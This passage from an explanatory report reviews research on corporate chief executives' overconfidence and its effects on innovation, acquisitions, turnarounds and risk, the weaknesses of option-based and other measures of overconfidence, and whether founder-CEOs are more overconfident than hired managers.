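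The result depended on the board. The researchers estimated that 8.3 of every 100 patents would be breakthroughs under an overconfident chief executive whose board had both expertise and power, but only 1.0 if the board had power without expertise. The overall average was 3.9. Directors counted as expert if they had served at other companies, in a range of industries, while those companies produced breakthroughs. A board counted as more powerful if it was independent, someone other than the chief executive chaired it, and its outside directors had long tenures and large shareholdings compared with the chief executive's.

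Kraft and colleagues think expert directors help an overconfident chief executive choose among his many ideas, and that he listens to them only if they can stop him. Powerful directors who don't understand the technology are more likely to block good projects along with bad ones. Companies that are good at breakthroughs may also recruit expert directors more easily, which would explain some of the difference.

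By contrast, Galasso and Simcoe found that overconfident executives did best with more authority. The studies cover different periods and measure different things, so both could be right. For example, an executive with few constraints might produce many useful patents but still need advice to produce a great one.

Other evidence on when overconfidence helps is also mixed. Guo, Huang and Lu found that companies had more patents and a higher value where more of the directors were overconfident. The effect on patents was concentrated in companies whose chief executive was overconfident too, so a skeptical board may not always be necessary. Research summarized by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2020) linked executive hubris to more innovation in China and in American high-tech industries. The link was weaker where resources were plentiful and the business environment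 was complex and changing fast, perhaps because such conditions distract overconfident managers. Kraft and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Mark Simon and Susan Houghton, which found that overconfident managers tended to launch pioneering products and that these products did worse than more modest ones.

### Rescuing a failing company

A company in trouble may need someone bold enough to change course. *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits* (Kowalzick, Ahrens and colleagues, 2023) examined 240 severe declines between 1992 and 2016 at large American companies that had once performed well. Recovery was worse when the chief executive who had led the company into decline was overconfident, and it improved when the board replaced him. When a new chief executive took over during the decline, the company recovered better if he was overconfident.

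Kowalzick and colleagues attribute this to whether the chief executive chose the failing strategy. An overconfident incumbent expected his strategy to succeed, so he tends to blame the decline on bad luck or treat it as a brief setback, and he changes too little. His successor did not choose the old strategy and loses nothing by admitting that it failed. He can put his confidence into a bold plan that reassures employees and lenders.

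The boards in this study chose whom to replace and when, so companies that changed leaders may already have had better boards or better prospects. If the finding holds, though, overconfidence can help or harm the same company depending on who made the earlier decisions. A company can benefit from this only if someone can remove the incumbent, which a controlling founder can prevent.

### Why research and not acquisitions?

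Investors in Malmendier and Tate's study reacted badly to acquisitions by overconfident chief executives, which is puzzling if overconfidence helps with research. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that the same trait explains both results. In their account, overconfidence makes a cautious manager willing to take worthwhile risks inside the company. It also makes him overestimate how well he can control a wider business, so he may use acquisitions to expand the company beyond what he can run. They did not test this possible explanation directly.

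Another reason, suggested by Roll's theory of takeovers, is that overconfident bidders drive up the price of a target. A company that starts its own research project usually pays what the scientists and equipment cost, however highly its chief executive rates the idea. He may still choose a bad project, but his enthusiasm does not raise its cost so directly.

### Performance on average

Two recent reviews combine many studies of chief executives' overconfidence and company performance. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues, 2022) covered 199 studies and found that overconfidence was good for performance on average, partly because overconfident executives took more strategic risks. The benefit was generally greater where managers had more freedom to act. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) also found a positive relationship,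 but a weak one.

A weak positive average is compatible with very large losses. Miao and colleagues describe one school of thought in which overconfident chief executives bring either big wins or big losses, with no consistent effect on the average. Combining studies also does not remove a flaw that many of them share. If researchers are more likely to call a chief executive overconfident when his company has done well, the combined average will also make overconfidence look better than it is.

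### What patents are worth

Much of the case for overconfident chief executives depends on patents, which are an imperfect measure of innovation. As *Religiosity and Innovation Attitudes* (2022) points out, companies can also protect an invention by keeping it secret or getting to market first, and the use of patents varies greatly between industries. A new chief executive who told the company's lawyers to patent everything would raise the count even if the company invented nothing more than before.

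Economists also disagree about whether patent protection encourages innovation. *Has EU accession boosted patents performance in the EU-13?* (2022) quotes Michele Boldrin and David Levine, who see "no empirical evidence" that patents increase innovation and productivity, alongside other researchers who think the evidence favors strong patent rights.

Citations are a better guide than a simple count of patents because they show that later inventors drew on the work, and earlier research has linked them to companies' market value. But they are spread very unevenly across companies. In Galasso and Simcoe's data, the median company obtained one patent a year, with 6 citations, while the average was 28 patents with 489 citations. A few very productive companies can therefore have a large influence on the results.

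Hirshleifer and colleagues found that overconfident chief executives were better at turning growth opportunities into company value, especially in innovative industries. This gives shareholders a stronger reason to want such executives than patents alone do.

### Gains and losses outside the company

A project that is good for shareholders may still be bad for other people. In the earlier example, the project with a 50 percent chance of success earned shareholders 25 on average. If its failure would also cost people outside the company 60, they lose 30 on average, which is more than shareholders gain. The cautious manager would have refused the project to protect his job, which would also have protected the people outside the company.

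Galasso and Simcoe note that outsiders can also benefit when a company explores new technology, because they learn from what it finds. If success in the example brought outsiders 80, their average gain of 40 would outweigh their average loss of 30, and the project would be worth doing after all. We can't tell which case is more common from patents, R&D spending or company value, because harm to outsiders lowers these measures only if the company has to pay for it.

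Recent theoretical papers differ on the economic benefits of overconfidence. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (2026) models competing innovators. The overconfident entrepreneurs in the model keep searching after bad news and so find better opportunities. Total output rises, but so does inequality, and results vary more widely. *Does Overconfidence Impede an Innovation Chain?* (2025) models an innovator and an investor. Some overconfidence about the market may raise the investor's profit, but overconfidence harms the innovator and the pair's combined performance.

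Wider variation in company results matters little to an investor with shares in a hundred companies, since gains on some make up for losses on others. But people harmed by one company's failure usually don't benefit from the successes of others, and if the failure is large enough, no number of successes elsewhere will make up for it.

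## How executive overconfidence is measured, and the case that the measures fail

Most of the research on both sides of this argument inferred what chief executives believed, usually from how long they held their stock options. Skeptics object that executives may hold options for reasons unrelated to overconfidence. If so, some studies may really have compared successful companies with unsuccessful ones, or patient executives with impatient ones.

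Random mistakes in classifying executives as overconfident tend to hide a real effect. Suppose overconfident executives make an acquisition in 16 percent of years and others in 11 percent. If the two groups are the same size and researchers misclassify a fifth of each, the figures become 15 and 12 percent, and the gap shrinks from five points to three. But a measure that is more likely to classify executives as overconfident when their companies are doing well can make an effect appear where none exists, because those companies also have more money for acquisitions and research.

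### Ordinary reasons to hold options

The option-based measure assumes that an executive who isn't overconfident will want to reduce his stake in his own company once his options are valuable enough. Kaplan and colleagues list four reasons why he might not. American executives generally owe income tax when they exercise options, so those who don't much mind the risk may wait in order to postpone the bill. Some executives hedge their stake, for instance through a contract under which a bank pays them if the share price falls. Others know, or have good reason to believe, that the shares are undervalued. And some boards require executives to keep their share awards until retirement or later.

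Share-price volatility can also give executives a reason to hold on to their options. An option gains value if the share price soars, but its holder can lose no more than the option's value if the price collapses, so options are worth more when prices swing widely. Heron and Lie, in *Do stock options overcome managerial risk aversion?*, found that executives were less likely to exercise early when their company's share price was more volatile. This complicates Hirshleifer and colleagues' finding that companies with overconfident chief executives have more volatile shares, because the volatility may have come first and led the executives to keep their options.

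The option-based measure can also miss confident executives. Sternberg and Witte (2009), in *Information‐based early exercise of US employee stock options*, argue that an executive who expects the share price to rise may sensibly exercise early and keep the shares, so that any later gain can qualify for the lower tax rate on capital gains. He is betting on his company as heavily as someone who holds his options to the last year, but the measure would count him as cautious.

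### When a rising share price does the work

To apply Malmendier and Tate's rule, researchers need the strike price and expiry date of each batch of options. Execucomp, the standard database on executive pay, did not include these before 2006. Many researchers therefore estimated how far an executive's options were in the money on average, and classed him as overconfident if the figure was high enough. *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting* (Hribar and Yang, 2016), for example, set the threshold at an average of 67 percent, which an executive had to reach at least twice between 2001 and 2010. Hirshleifer and colleagues used a similar measure, as did Banerjee and colleagues.

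Suppose two executives receive options with a strike price of 50 and neither exercises them. One company's shares rise to 60, putting the options 20 percent in the money, and the other's rise to 100, putting them 100 percent in the money. Only the second executive counts as overconfident, though both did the same thing. Malmendier and Tate warn that researchers using these averages must adjust carefully for share returns, or they will mistake a rising share price for overconfidence.

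Malmendier and Tate's own rule has a milder form of the problem, since an executive can hold valuable options only if the share price has gone up. In their research on acquisitions, they therefore also used a variant called Holder 67, which compares only executives who have had options at least 67 percent in the money with five years left to run. Those who kept the options had 1.62 times the others' odds of making an acquisition, so a rising share price alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the restriction cuts the data from 3,911 company-years to 1,667.

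The main rule also classifies an executive as overconfident for his whole tenure, including the years before he first held an option too long. When Malmendier and Tate counted only the years afterwards, overconfident executives' odds of making an acquisition were 1.48 times those of their peers, down from 1.65, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

### Share purchases, press coverage and language

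An executive who buys more of his company's shares adds to a risk he is already overexposed to. Malmendier and Tate classed long-serving chief executives as overconfident if, during their first five years in the data, they were net buyers in more years than they were net sellers, and then examined their companies' later investment. A wish to postpone tax cannot explain these purchases, but an executive may buy shares to reassure investors or because the board expects it. The measure also classed 97 of 158 executives (61 percent) as overconfident, compared with 85 of 661 (13 percent) under the rule based on holding options into the final year before expiry. The two measures can hardly be applying the same threshold to the same trait.

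Researchers have also used press coverage. Malmendier and Tate searched five leading publications for articles that described a chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic," and for others that used words such as "cautious," "reliable" or "frugal." Hribar and Yang note that an executive's shareholdings could more plausibly cause his decisions than a journalist's description of him could. But few articles describe any one executive in these terms. On average, a chief executive appeared in about nine articles a year, and each kind of description turned up less than once in ten years, so one reporter's choice of adjective could decide how researchers classified him.

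Other researchers have counted first-person statements in letters to shareholders. But someone else often writes at least part of these letters, so a boastful tone may come from the publicity department rather than the chief executive.

### Forecasts of company earnings

Many companies publish earnings forecasts, which show what a chief executive believes more directly than his stock options do. Forecasts can also distinguish overestimation from overprecision. A chief executive whose forecasts are repeatedly too high is probably too optimistic, and one whose company's earnings keep falling outside the range he gave is probably too sure of himself.

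Hribar and Yang found that chief executives classified as overconfident based on their option holdings or press coverage issued more optimistic forecasts with narrower ranges. The optimism supports the option-based measure. The narrow ranges are harder to explain because, as Huang and colleagues point out, overprecision (too much certainty in one's own estimates) should lead executives to exercise their options early, while the measure treats late exercise as the sign of overconfidence.

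Huang and colleagues studied 20,300 earnings forecasts from 2001 to 2014 and found that actual earnings fell outside the forecast range 67 percent of the time. Chief executives who gave unusually narrow ranges were more likely to make acquisitions, especially in other industries. Those whose forecasts were unusually optimistic did not invest more. These results support Malmendier and Tate's finding that overconfident chief executives buy more companies, but not their explanation that these executives overestimate what they can earn from a deal.

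Forecasts are also a flawed measure of overconfidence. A single miss may be bad luck, and some companies deliberately forecast low so that they can beat expectations. Companies also rarely say how confident they are that results will fall within a forecast range, so it is unclear how many misses would indicate overconfidence.

### Asking finance chiefs directly

A survey can avoid that last difficulty by stating the probability. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010) used a quarterly survey, from June 2001 to March 2011, that asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the return on the S&P 500 index over the next year. The executives also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If they judged their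 uncertainty correctly, the return should have fallen between the two figures about 80 percent of the time.

Across 13,346 forecasts, it did so 36.3 percent of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, the figure was only 59 percent.

This is weaker evidence than 13,346 forecasts might suggest, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was predicting the same return, so one crash could prove hundreds of people wrong at once. None of the 280 finance chiefs surveyed in early 2008 gave a range low enough to include the collapse that followed. The width of the ranges is better evidence because it does not depend on what happened next. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80 percent of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4 percent of the finance chiefs gave a range wider than that.

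Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the survey and found that returns fell inside the forecast ranges even less often after 2011, 24 percent of the time. The finance chiefs were far too sure of their forecasts but not too optimistic about the market, since the average forecast and the average return over the whole period were both 5 percent. After a miss, they widened their next range by only about two points, and those who were most overprecise at the start adjusted least.

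The response rate in each survey was only 5 to 8 percent, and finance chiefs may think differently from chief executives. But Ben-David and colleagues cite a Japanese study that found similar overprecision among chief executives. Ben-David and colleagues also found that finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the market gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects. The companies of these finance chiefs seemed to invest and borrow more, although the data could not show that overprecision was the cause.

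The survey is good evidence that overprecision is common among senior executives, but it doesn't show whether the chief executives who hold their options too long are overconfident.

### How far the measures agree

If several measures capture the same trait, they should tend to pick out the same people. In *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?* (2014), Hill, Kern and White tested this with seven measures for the chief executives of 94 large American companies in 2000. The measures were first-person language, press coverage, recent share performance, company investment, the chief executive's pay relative to the next-highest-paid executive's, his share purchases and the value of his unexercised options.

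Only six of the 21 possible pairs of the seven measures were significantly correlated. Hill and colleagues also used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of hidden causes, or factors, that could explain why the measures rise and fall together. They found three factors, but a single trait should have produced one.

The six significantly correlated pairs are all the possible pairings of four measures: press coverage, share performance, investment and the value of unexercised options. Language, relative pay and share purchases were not significantly correlated with any other measure. The strongest correlation, 0.55, was between option value and share performance. A company whose share price has risen tends to get good press and have money to invest, and its chief executive's options become more valuable. Success could therefore explain why these four measures are correlated, even if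 none of them captures overconfidence.

Hill and colleagues then asked 45 scholars whether a short description of each measure best reflected overconfidence or something else. One group of 15 saw the term "overconfidence," another saw "hubris" and the third saw "self-confidence level." A common standard requires 80 percent agreement, but no measure got more than 53 percent in any group. Share purchases got 53 percent in all three. Unexercised options got between 40 and 47 percent, and only one of the 45 scholars chose recent company performance.

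These results count more against the looser measures than against Malmendier and Tate's original rule. Hill and colleagues used the total value of an executive's unexercised options, which depends heavily on the share price. The description they gave the scholars did not mention that the executive had held the options for years, almost until they expired. The low votes for performance, press praise and relative pay also don't refute Hayward and Hambrick's research on takeover premiums, which treated recent success and media praise as causes of overconfidence, because success can cause overconfidence without being a good measure of it.

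The original rule also gives inconsistent results. Malmendier and Tate applied it to American chief executives using two databases, one that recorded when executives exercised their options and another that listed the options they still held. The two versions should have identified the same people, but their correlation was only 0.56. If each version classed 40 of 100 executives as overconfident, that correlation would mean both classed the same 29 or so as overconfident, and each included about 11 that the other did not.

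Malmendier and Tate could not fully explain the difference, though the two versions came closer together in the most recent years, when both classed about 40 percent of chief executives as overconfident. The share was about 20 percent in their data for 1980 to 1994. Executives may have grown more confident during the long rise in share prices. But companies also granted far more options, which gave executives more chances to hold one too long.

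The choice of database affected the results too. With the records of exercised options, overconfident chief executives' investment again followed company cash flow more closely than their peers' did. The records of options still held, which begin only in 2006, showed no significant difference. Malmendier and Tate suggest that money was so scarce in the recession that every company's investment depended on its cash.

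### The defense against rival explanations

Malmendier and Tate have tested several of the innocent explanations for why executives hold on to their options. If executives waited because they had private information, waiting should have been profitable. But among those who kept options that were at least 67 percent in the money in their fifth year, the average executive beat the S&P 500 only 45.86 percent of the time.

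If private information were the explanation, an executive's behavior should also vary over time, because he would hold his options before good news and exercise them before bad news. Instead, Malmendier and Tate found that executives who had held such options in the past were more likely to do so again. This is good evidence against private information but not against the other explanations, because a taste for risk can last a lifetime and a company rule against selling applies every year.

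Malmendier and Tate answer the tax and risk explanations with evidence from company decisions. A wish to postpone tax gives an executive no reason to tie his company's investment to its cash flow. A taste for risk should make him more willing to borrow when cash is short, which would weaken that link. Later studies found that companies with overconfident chief executives also paid smaller dividends and issued less equity, as Malmendier and Tate's theory predicts. The two argue that it is reassuring to find the expected result in so many different settings.

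These settings are less independent than they look, because an executive who correctly believed his shares were undervalued would also hold his options, avoid issuing new shares and keep cash in the company. The main evidence against this explanation is still that executives who held their options did not, on average, profit by waiting.

### Interviews with future chief executives

Kaplan and colleagues compared the option-based measure with independent assessments of executives' personalities. They obtained reports on more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs from ghSMART, a consulting firm that interviews each candidate for about four hours and grades 30 characteristics. Most of the interviews took place before the candidates became chief executives, so later success or failure could not have influenced those grades. They identified 67 candidates who went on to run public companies, nine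 of whom counted as overconfident by Malmendier and Tate's rule.

Those nine scored significantly lower than the other 58 on listening and on openness to criticism, both weaknesses that psychologists have found in overconfident people. The nine also scored lower on analytical skills, organization and keeping commitments, which matches earlier research. But Kaplan and colleagues had expected overconfident executives to be calmer under pressure and to move faster, and the nine scored lower on both.

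They also scored lower on creativity, which is some evidence against the argument that overconfident chief executives are better innovators. But an executive can increase a company's patents by funding other people's ideas, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

Lower general ability might also explain the results. ghSMART's grades tend to rise and fall together, and Kaplan and colleagues treat the common element as general ability. The nine scored lower on this too, so they might have scored badly on listening without being especially overconfident. Kaplan and colleagues reply that incompetent people often overrate themselves because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. They also found that investment followed cash flow more closely under less able chief executives, but that the option-based measure still mattered after they adjusted for ability and other characteristics.

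The group had only nine people, so a few unusual executives could have produced much of the pattern. ghSMART also did not grade overconfidence itself, so the study links the option-based measure only to traits that often accompany overconfidence. That link makes the measure more credible, but a larger study that tested chief executives' beliefs directly would be much more convincing.

### Recent attempts at better measures

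Researchers are still developing direct tests of overconfidence. *Construction and validation of an overconfidence scale in investment decisions* (Costa, Soares and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire with ten questions each on overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. The questionnaire had good statistical properties among 380 Brazilian participants, but it concerns personal investment decisions and would need testing on chief executives.

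Computers may be able to estimate executives' personality traits from their speech, without a questionnaire. *Measuring CEO Meanness* (Smulowitz, 2026) describes a method that uses chief executives' answers to analysts' questions, which are harder to script than prepared remarks. The method trains a model on answers from executives whose personality scores are known, then uses it to estimate scores for thousands of others. In earlier research by Harrison and colleagues, such estimates correlated at 0.62 to 0.67 with directly assessed traits, far better than simple word counts did. Researchers could train a similar model to estimate overconfidence, but they would first need good direct tests of a reasonably large group of chief executives.

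### Findings that do not depend on options

The finding that overconfident chief executives make more acquisitions still has support even without the option-based measure. Malmendier and Tate got similar main results using press descriptions, and Huang and colleagues used earnings forecasts to show that overprecise executives make more acquisitions. But without the option-based measure, it is less clear whether these executives overestimate the gains from a deal or underestimate its risks.

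In *Does Overconfidence Affect Corporate Investment?*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) also present supplementary evidence from press portrayals for the link between cash and investment. Hirshleifer and colleagues' finding that overconfident chief executives get more patents in innovative industries also holds when press descriptions are used to measure overconfidence.

Galasso and Simcoe's results on patents, Banerjee and colleagues' on shareholder lawsuits, and Xu's on acquisition waves all depend on measuring overconfidence through executives' stock options. If that measure fails, both the case for overconfidence and the case against it lose some of their evidence, but not all of it.

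Press descriptions are an imperfect substitute, because journalists may also be more likely to call an executive confident when his company is doing well. The estimated size of an effect can depend heavily on the measure, too. Hirshleifer and colleagues' estimate of the extra patents at innovative companies was about twice as large with press descriptions as with options.

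## Whether founders are more overconfident than hired chief executives

Most research on overconfident chief executives does not distinguish founders from hired managers. The distinction matters for unchecked control because founders are the chief executives most likely to hold enough votes to choose the board. If they are also more overconfident than hired managers, the chief executives who most need oversight are under the weakest checks.

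Writers on founders often conflate three claims: that founders take more risk than hired managers, that they misjudge the odds, and that their companies do worse. Any of these can be true without the others. A founder may understand the odds and take a large risk anyway, because he likes risk or because nobody can dismiss him if it goes wrong. Another may badly overrate his chances and still do well because he is very good at his job.

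### How new owners rate their chances

In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become small-business owners. About two thirds had started their business, and most of the others had bought theirs. The owners rated the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours."

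On average, the business owners put their own chances of success at 8.1 in 10 and those of similar businesses at 5.9 in 10. A third were certain they would succeed. Sixty-eight percent rated their own chances above those of similar businesses, and 5 percent rated them lower.

The odds that owners gave similar businesses are a better yardstick for their answers than survival rates. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner, but someone who sells a thriving shop after three years has not failed, and the survey question neither defined success nor set a deadline. Whatever the owners meant by success, they presumably meant the same thing in both answers. A large and varied group of businesses is unlikely to outperform similar ones by as much as the owners expected, so the owners were overplacing themselves.

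The owners' optimism also had very little to do with how well prepared they were. Education, business experience, starting capital and six other characteristics together explained about 1 percent of the variation in the odds they gave themselves. Owners who had just opened were as hopeful as those who had been in business for 16 months or more.

However, the typical owner answered the survey a year after taking over the business, while working at least 60 hours a week and having invested over $20,000. People tend to see a choice more favorably once they have made it, and Cooper and colleagues think this explains much of the optimism. The owners may have been more realistic beforehand, so the survey can't show that overconfidence led them into business.

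### Too many entrants

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo used an experiment to measure people's willingness to compete before they committed themselves. In each round, participants decided separately whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The winners shared $50, every other entrant lost $10, and people who stayed out neither gained nor lost.

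If the market had room for two winners and seven people entered, the two winners would gain a total of $50 and the other five would lose a total of $50, so the group would break even. An eighth entrant would push the group into a loss.

In some rounds of the experiment, chance decided how the entrants ranked, and in others a test of skill did. More people entered when rank depended on skill. The same people played both versions for the same prizes, so a general liking for risk cannot explain the difference. They also forecast fairly well how many others would enter, so they had not overlooked the competition.

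The difference was largest when Camerer and Lovallo told people, before they volunteered, that skill would affect their winnings. This attracted people who thought they were good at such tests, but the volunteers did not sufficiently consider that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this mistake reference group neglect. A talented cook opening a restaurant makes this mistake if he compares himself with people in general instead of with others who cook well enough to open one.

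Grieco and Hogarth offer a different explanation, which they tested in an experiment. They argue that people prefer uncertain bets on things they feel competent at, and that overconfidence plays no part. For example, someone might rather bet on his answer to a history question than on a coin toss, even if he knows his chances are even in both cases. If Grieco and Hogarth are right, telling would-be entrepreneurs the true odds would not deter many of them.

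The difficulty of the task matters too. Don Moore and Daylian Cain found in 2007 that too many people entered easy contests and too few entered hard ones. This fits Moore and Healy's explanation of why people tend to rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones. Opening a café may therefore attract more overconfident people than building a rocket company, even though the rocket company is riskier.

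### Sure of themselves, but no fonder of risk

Founders might also differ from managers mainly in their appetite for risk. The management researchers Lowell Busenitz and Jay Barney compared the two groups in 1997, using a survey of 219 people, and found that the entrepreneurs were significantly more confident. *Entrepreneurial Risk and Strategic Decision Making* (Busenitz, 1999) describes what appears to be the same group: 124 founders, whose companies were 1.7 years old on average, and 95 managers from two companies that each had more than 10,000 employees.

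Each participant answered five questions about causes of death, such as whether cancer or heart disease kills more Americans, and said how sure they were of each answer, from 50 percent for a pure guess to 100 percent. Busenitz calculated overconfidence by subtracting the percentage of correct answers from the person's average confidence. Someone who was 68 percent sure on average and got three of the five right, or 60 percent, had an overconfidence score of 8 points.

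The founders averaged 10.6 points and the managers 4.5. A second set of averages in the same paper is lower, at 7 and about 1, but the gap is still about six points. On a questionnaire about willingness to take risks, the founders scored 5.47 out of 8 and the managers 5.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Busenitz concluded that entrepreneurs take risky paths because they see less risk in them, rather than because they enjoy danger.

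Six points is a small gap on a five-question quiz, where each answer is worth 20 points. The founders also had less formal education, and a person who knows less but feels equally sure will score as more overconfident. The difference remained after Busenitz adjusted for education. But the quiz mixes overestimation with overprecision, as the absinthe question does, and someone who is too sure about causes of death may still judge their own business well.

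The founders were also more likely to rely on personal experience and rules of thumb. In one problem, a man has had bad luck with foreign machines, but an industry report based on extensive testing ranks a foreign machine well above an American one. Founders were much more likely than managers to choose and justify their answers without statistical reasoning. Busenitz thinks this may help them, because anyone who waited for good statistics before starting a company might never start. The gap was much clearer on these problems than on the quiz.

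### Founders who run large companies

The founder of a small new business may have little in common with the founder of a company worth billions. In *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) were, to their knowledge, the first to test whether founders are still more overconfident than hired chief executives in large public companies. They had reason to doubt this, because chief executives need different skills as a company grows, and founders who do not become more like professional managers may lose the job.

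Lee and colleagues studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and smaller American companies, from 2008 to 2012. They used four measures, and founders appeared more overconfident on every one:

- In their personal tweets, founders used substantially fewer negative words than professional CEOs.
- They also used fewer negative words when speaking on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts.
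- Their companies were more likely to publish earnings forecasts that turned out too high.
- Founders were more likely to keep stock options that they could have exercised at a profit.

The tweets and earnings calls are the weakest evidence. Better company performance did not seem to explain the founders' more cheerful tone, but that tone may be salesmanship or just the way founders talk. Hired executives may also choose their words more carefully because a board can dismiss them more easily.

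The forecasts are better evidence because researchers can compare them with the company's actual earnings. But if hired CEOs deliberately forecast low more often than founders do, founders' forecasts will more often be too high even when both groups privately expect the right figure.

The option result has the usual weaknesses of option-based measures, and it is harder to interpret for founders. They often know their companies better than hired managers do, so they are more likely to be right when they think the shares are undervalued. But founders usually have much of their money in the company already, which gives cautious ones more reason to cash in their options early.

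Four such different measures agree, so founders of large companies are probably more optimistic about their firms than professional CEOs are. The forecasts are the main evidence on whether that optimism goes beyond the facts. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Daniel Forbes of 108 founders and hired managers at new ventures, in which the founders were again more confident. The difference therefore does not come only from comparing small companies with large ones.

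Lee and colleagues found that investors seemed unaware of founders' overconfidence. This contributes to investors overvaluing the companies, according to *Disposable confidence*, Outlook Business' summary of a working-paper version of the research. The summary attributes founders' overconfidence to their temperament and professional CEOs' to their organization and past experience. If so, founders are likely to remain overconfident when their circumstances change, whereas professional CEOs might become more realistic.

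### More investment and more risk

Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, compared founders with other chief executives at 2,327 large American companies between 1992 and 2002. A founder or co-founder was in charge in about 11 percent of company-years. Founder-led companies spent up to 22 percent more on research and development than the others, and up to 38 percent more on plant and equipment.

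Founder-led companies also had more volatile share prices, with average annual volatility of 50 percent compared with 38 percent at other companies. Some of this difference reflects their age and industry. The typical founder-led company was 20 years old, compared with 42 for other companies, and founders ran a particularly large share of electronics, computer and healthcare companies.

Later research mostly agrees that founders take more risk, though not of every kind. Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, found higher overall and operational risk at founder-led S&P 1500 companies but lower financial risk. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* used a large survey of Chinese chief executives, found that founders took more risk than hired executives, and attributed the difference to overconfidence. The difference was smaller when the chief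 executive also chaired the board, although one might expect an overconfident founder with more power to take more risk.

*Do founder CEOs and overconfidence affect firm risk?* examined companies with a two-tier system, where one board manages the company and another supervises it. It found that overconfident chief executives reduced their companies' risk, and that being a founder made no difference to this effect.

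Factors other than overconfidence could explain why founders invest more. Fahlenbrach notes that founders are less likely to lose their jobs, tend to regard the company as their life's achievement and may know more about how it works. Job security alone could make them less cautious than hired managers, even if both judged the odds correctly.

Fahlenbrach found that founders made more focused acquisitions, and he found no evidence that investors reacted badly to them. In Malmendier and Tate's research, investors disliked overconfident executives' deals. If founders are overconfident, their overconfidence does not seem to lead them into the same bad deals.

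### Founders' results

Fahlenbrach also calculated that an investor who put equal amounts into every founder-led company in his data, updating the list each July from 1993, would have earned 8.3 percent a year more than a benchmark. The benchmark allowed for market movements, company size, recent returns and how expensive the shares were. The figure fell to 4.4 percent after further adjustments for, among other things, the company's age and industry and the chief executive's tenure and shareholding.

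When Fahlenbrach left out most technology companies, including Microsoft, Dell and Oracle, the founder-led companies still did significantly better than the benchmark. But Narayanan Jayaraman and colleagues found no overall difference in an earlier study of 47 founder-led companies from 1980 to 1991, so the advantage may depend on the period.

These returns make it harder to conclude that founders are overconfident. Founders who thought their shares were undervalued in the 1990s were right on average, and keeping their options would have been sensible. Lee and colleagues' evidence that investors miss founders' overconfidence comes from a later period, after investors may have learned to pay more for founder-led companies.

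A founder can also be overconfident and beat the market. Suppose investors expect a company's profits to grow by 10 percent, the founder expects 30 percent, and profits actually grow by 20 percent. The founder's forecast was as far off as the investors', but his shareholders did well because profits grew faster than investors expected.

### Whether founders cause the success

Founder-led companies may do well because founders are good at running them, or because founders stay on when a company has good prospects and leave when it does not. Economists have tried to separate these explanations by finding something that affects whether a founder is in charge but is otherwise unrelated to the company's performance.

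In a 2009 study, Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira used founders' deaths to test whether founder-CEOs make companies more valuable or just remain in charge of valuable ones. A dead founder can't be chief executive, and whether a founder is alive should have little to do with the company's current prospects once other differences between companies are taken into account. According to Fahlenbrach, they traced the founders of 258 large companies and assumed that the founders of another 63, all incorporated before 1930, had died. They concluded that founder-CEOs probably do make companies more valuable.

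The method depends on adjusting properly for company age, because companies whose founders have died tend to be old, and old companies differ from young ones in many other ways.

Fahlenbrach had too many companies to trace every founder, so he used incorporation before 1940 as a rough sign that the founders were dead, and combined it with whether the company bore a founder's name when it went public. By one of his estimates, having a founder as CEO raised the ratio of a company's market value to the accounting value of its assets by 26 percent. The name is a questionable guide because founders who name companies after themselves may be prouder or more ambitious than other founders, which could affect how they run the companies.

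He also compared companies before and after a founder handed over to a successor. The same measure of value was 12.7 percent higher under the founder. This rules out lasting differences between companies as the explanation, but founders may choose to leave when the best years of growth are over, and the lower value under the successor would then reflect a slowdown that was coming anyway.

The master's thesis *Founder-CEOs and Firm Value* (Pettersson and Zymeri, 2026) also found significantly higher valuations at founder-led companies, using more recent data on 1,578 American companies from 2010 to 2024. Higher valuations could mean that founders run companies well, or that investors expect too much of them. But *Patrolling the Securities Laws* cites research that also links founder-CEOs to higher profits relative to assets and to lower borrowing costs. Investors' excessive optimism can't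 explain the higher profits, and lenders have little reason to share it, since they gain nothing extra if a founder's boldest plans succeed.

### The founders who are missing

These results cover only founders who were still in charge when their companies had become large. Suppose 1,000 founders each put $10 million into a bold plan. Twenty of them build companies worth $400 million each, and the rest lose everything, so the group turns $10 billion into $8 billion, a loss of 20 percent. Another 1,000 founders choose modest plans that turn each $10 million into $11 million, and their companies stay small. A researcher who studies only large companies will find 20 bold founders and no cautious ones, and may conclude that bold plans earn more, although the cautious founders did better on average.

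Fahlenbrach's calculation of returns avoids part of this problem because it included companies that later failed and used only information that investors had at the time. The data covered only large companies, though, so investors can use his results to judge whether to buy shares in an established founder-led company, but not whether starting one was a good bet.

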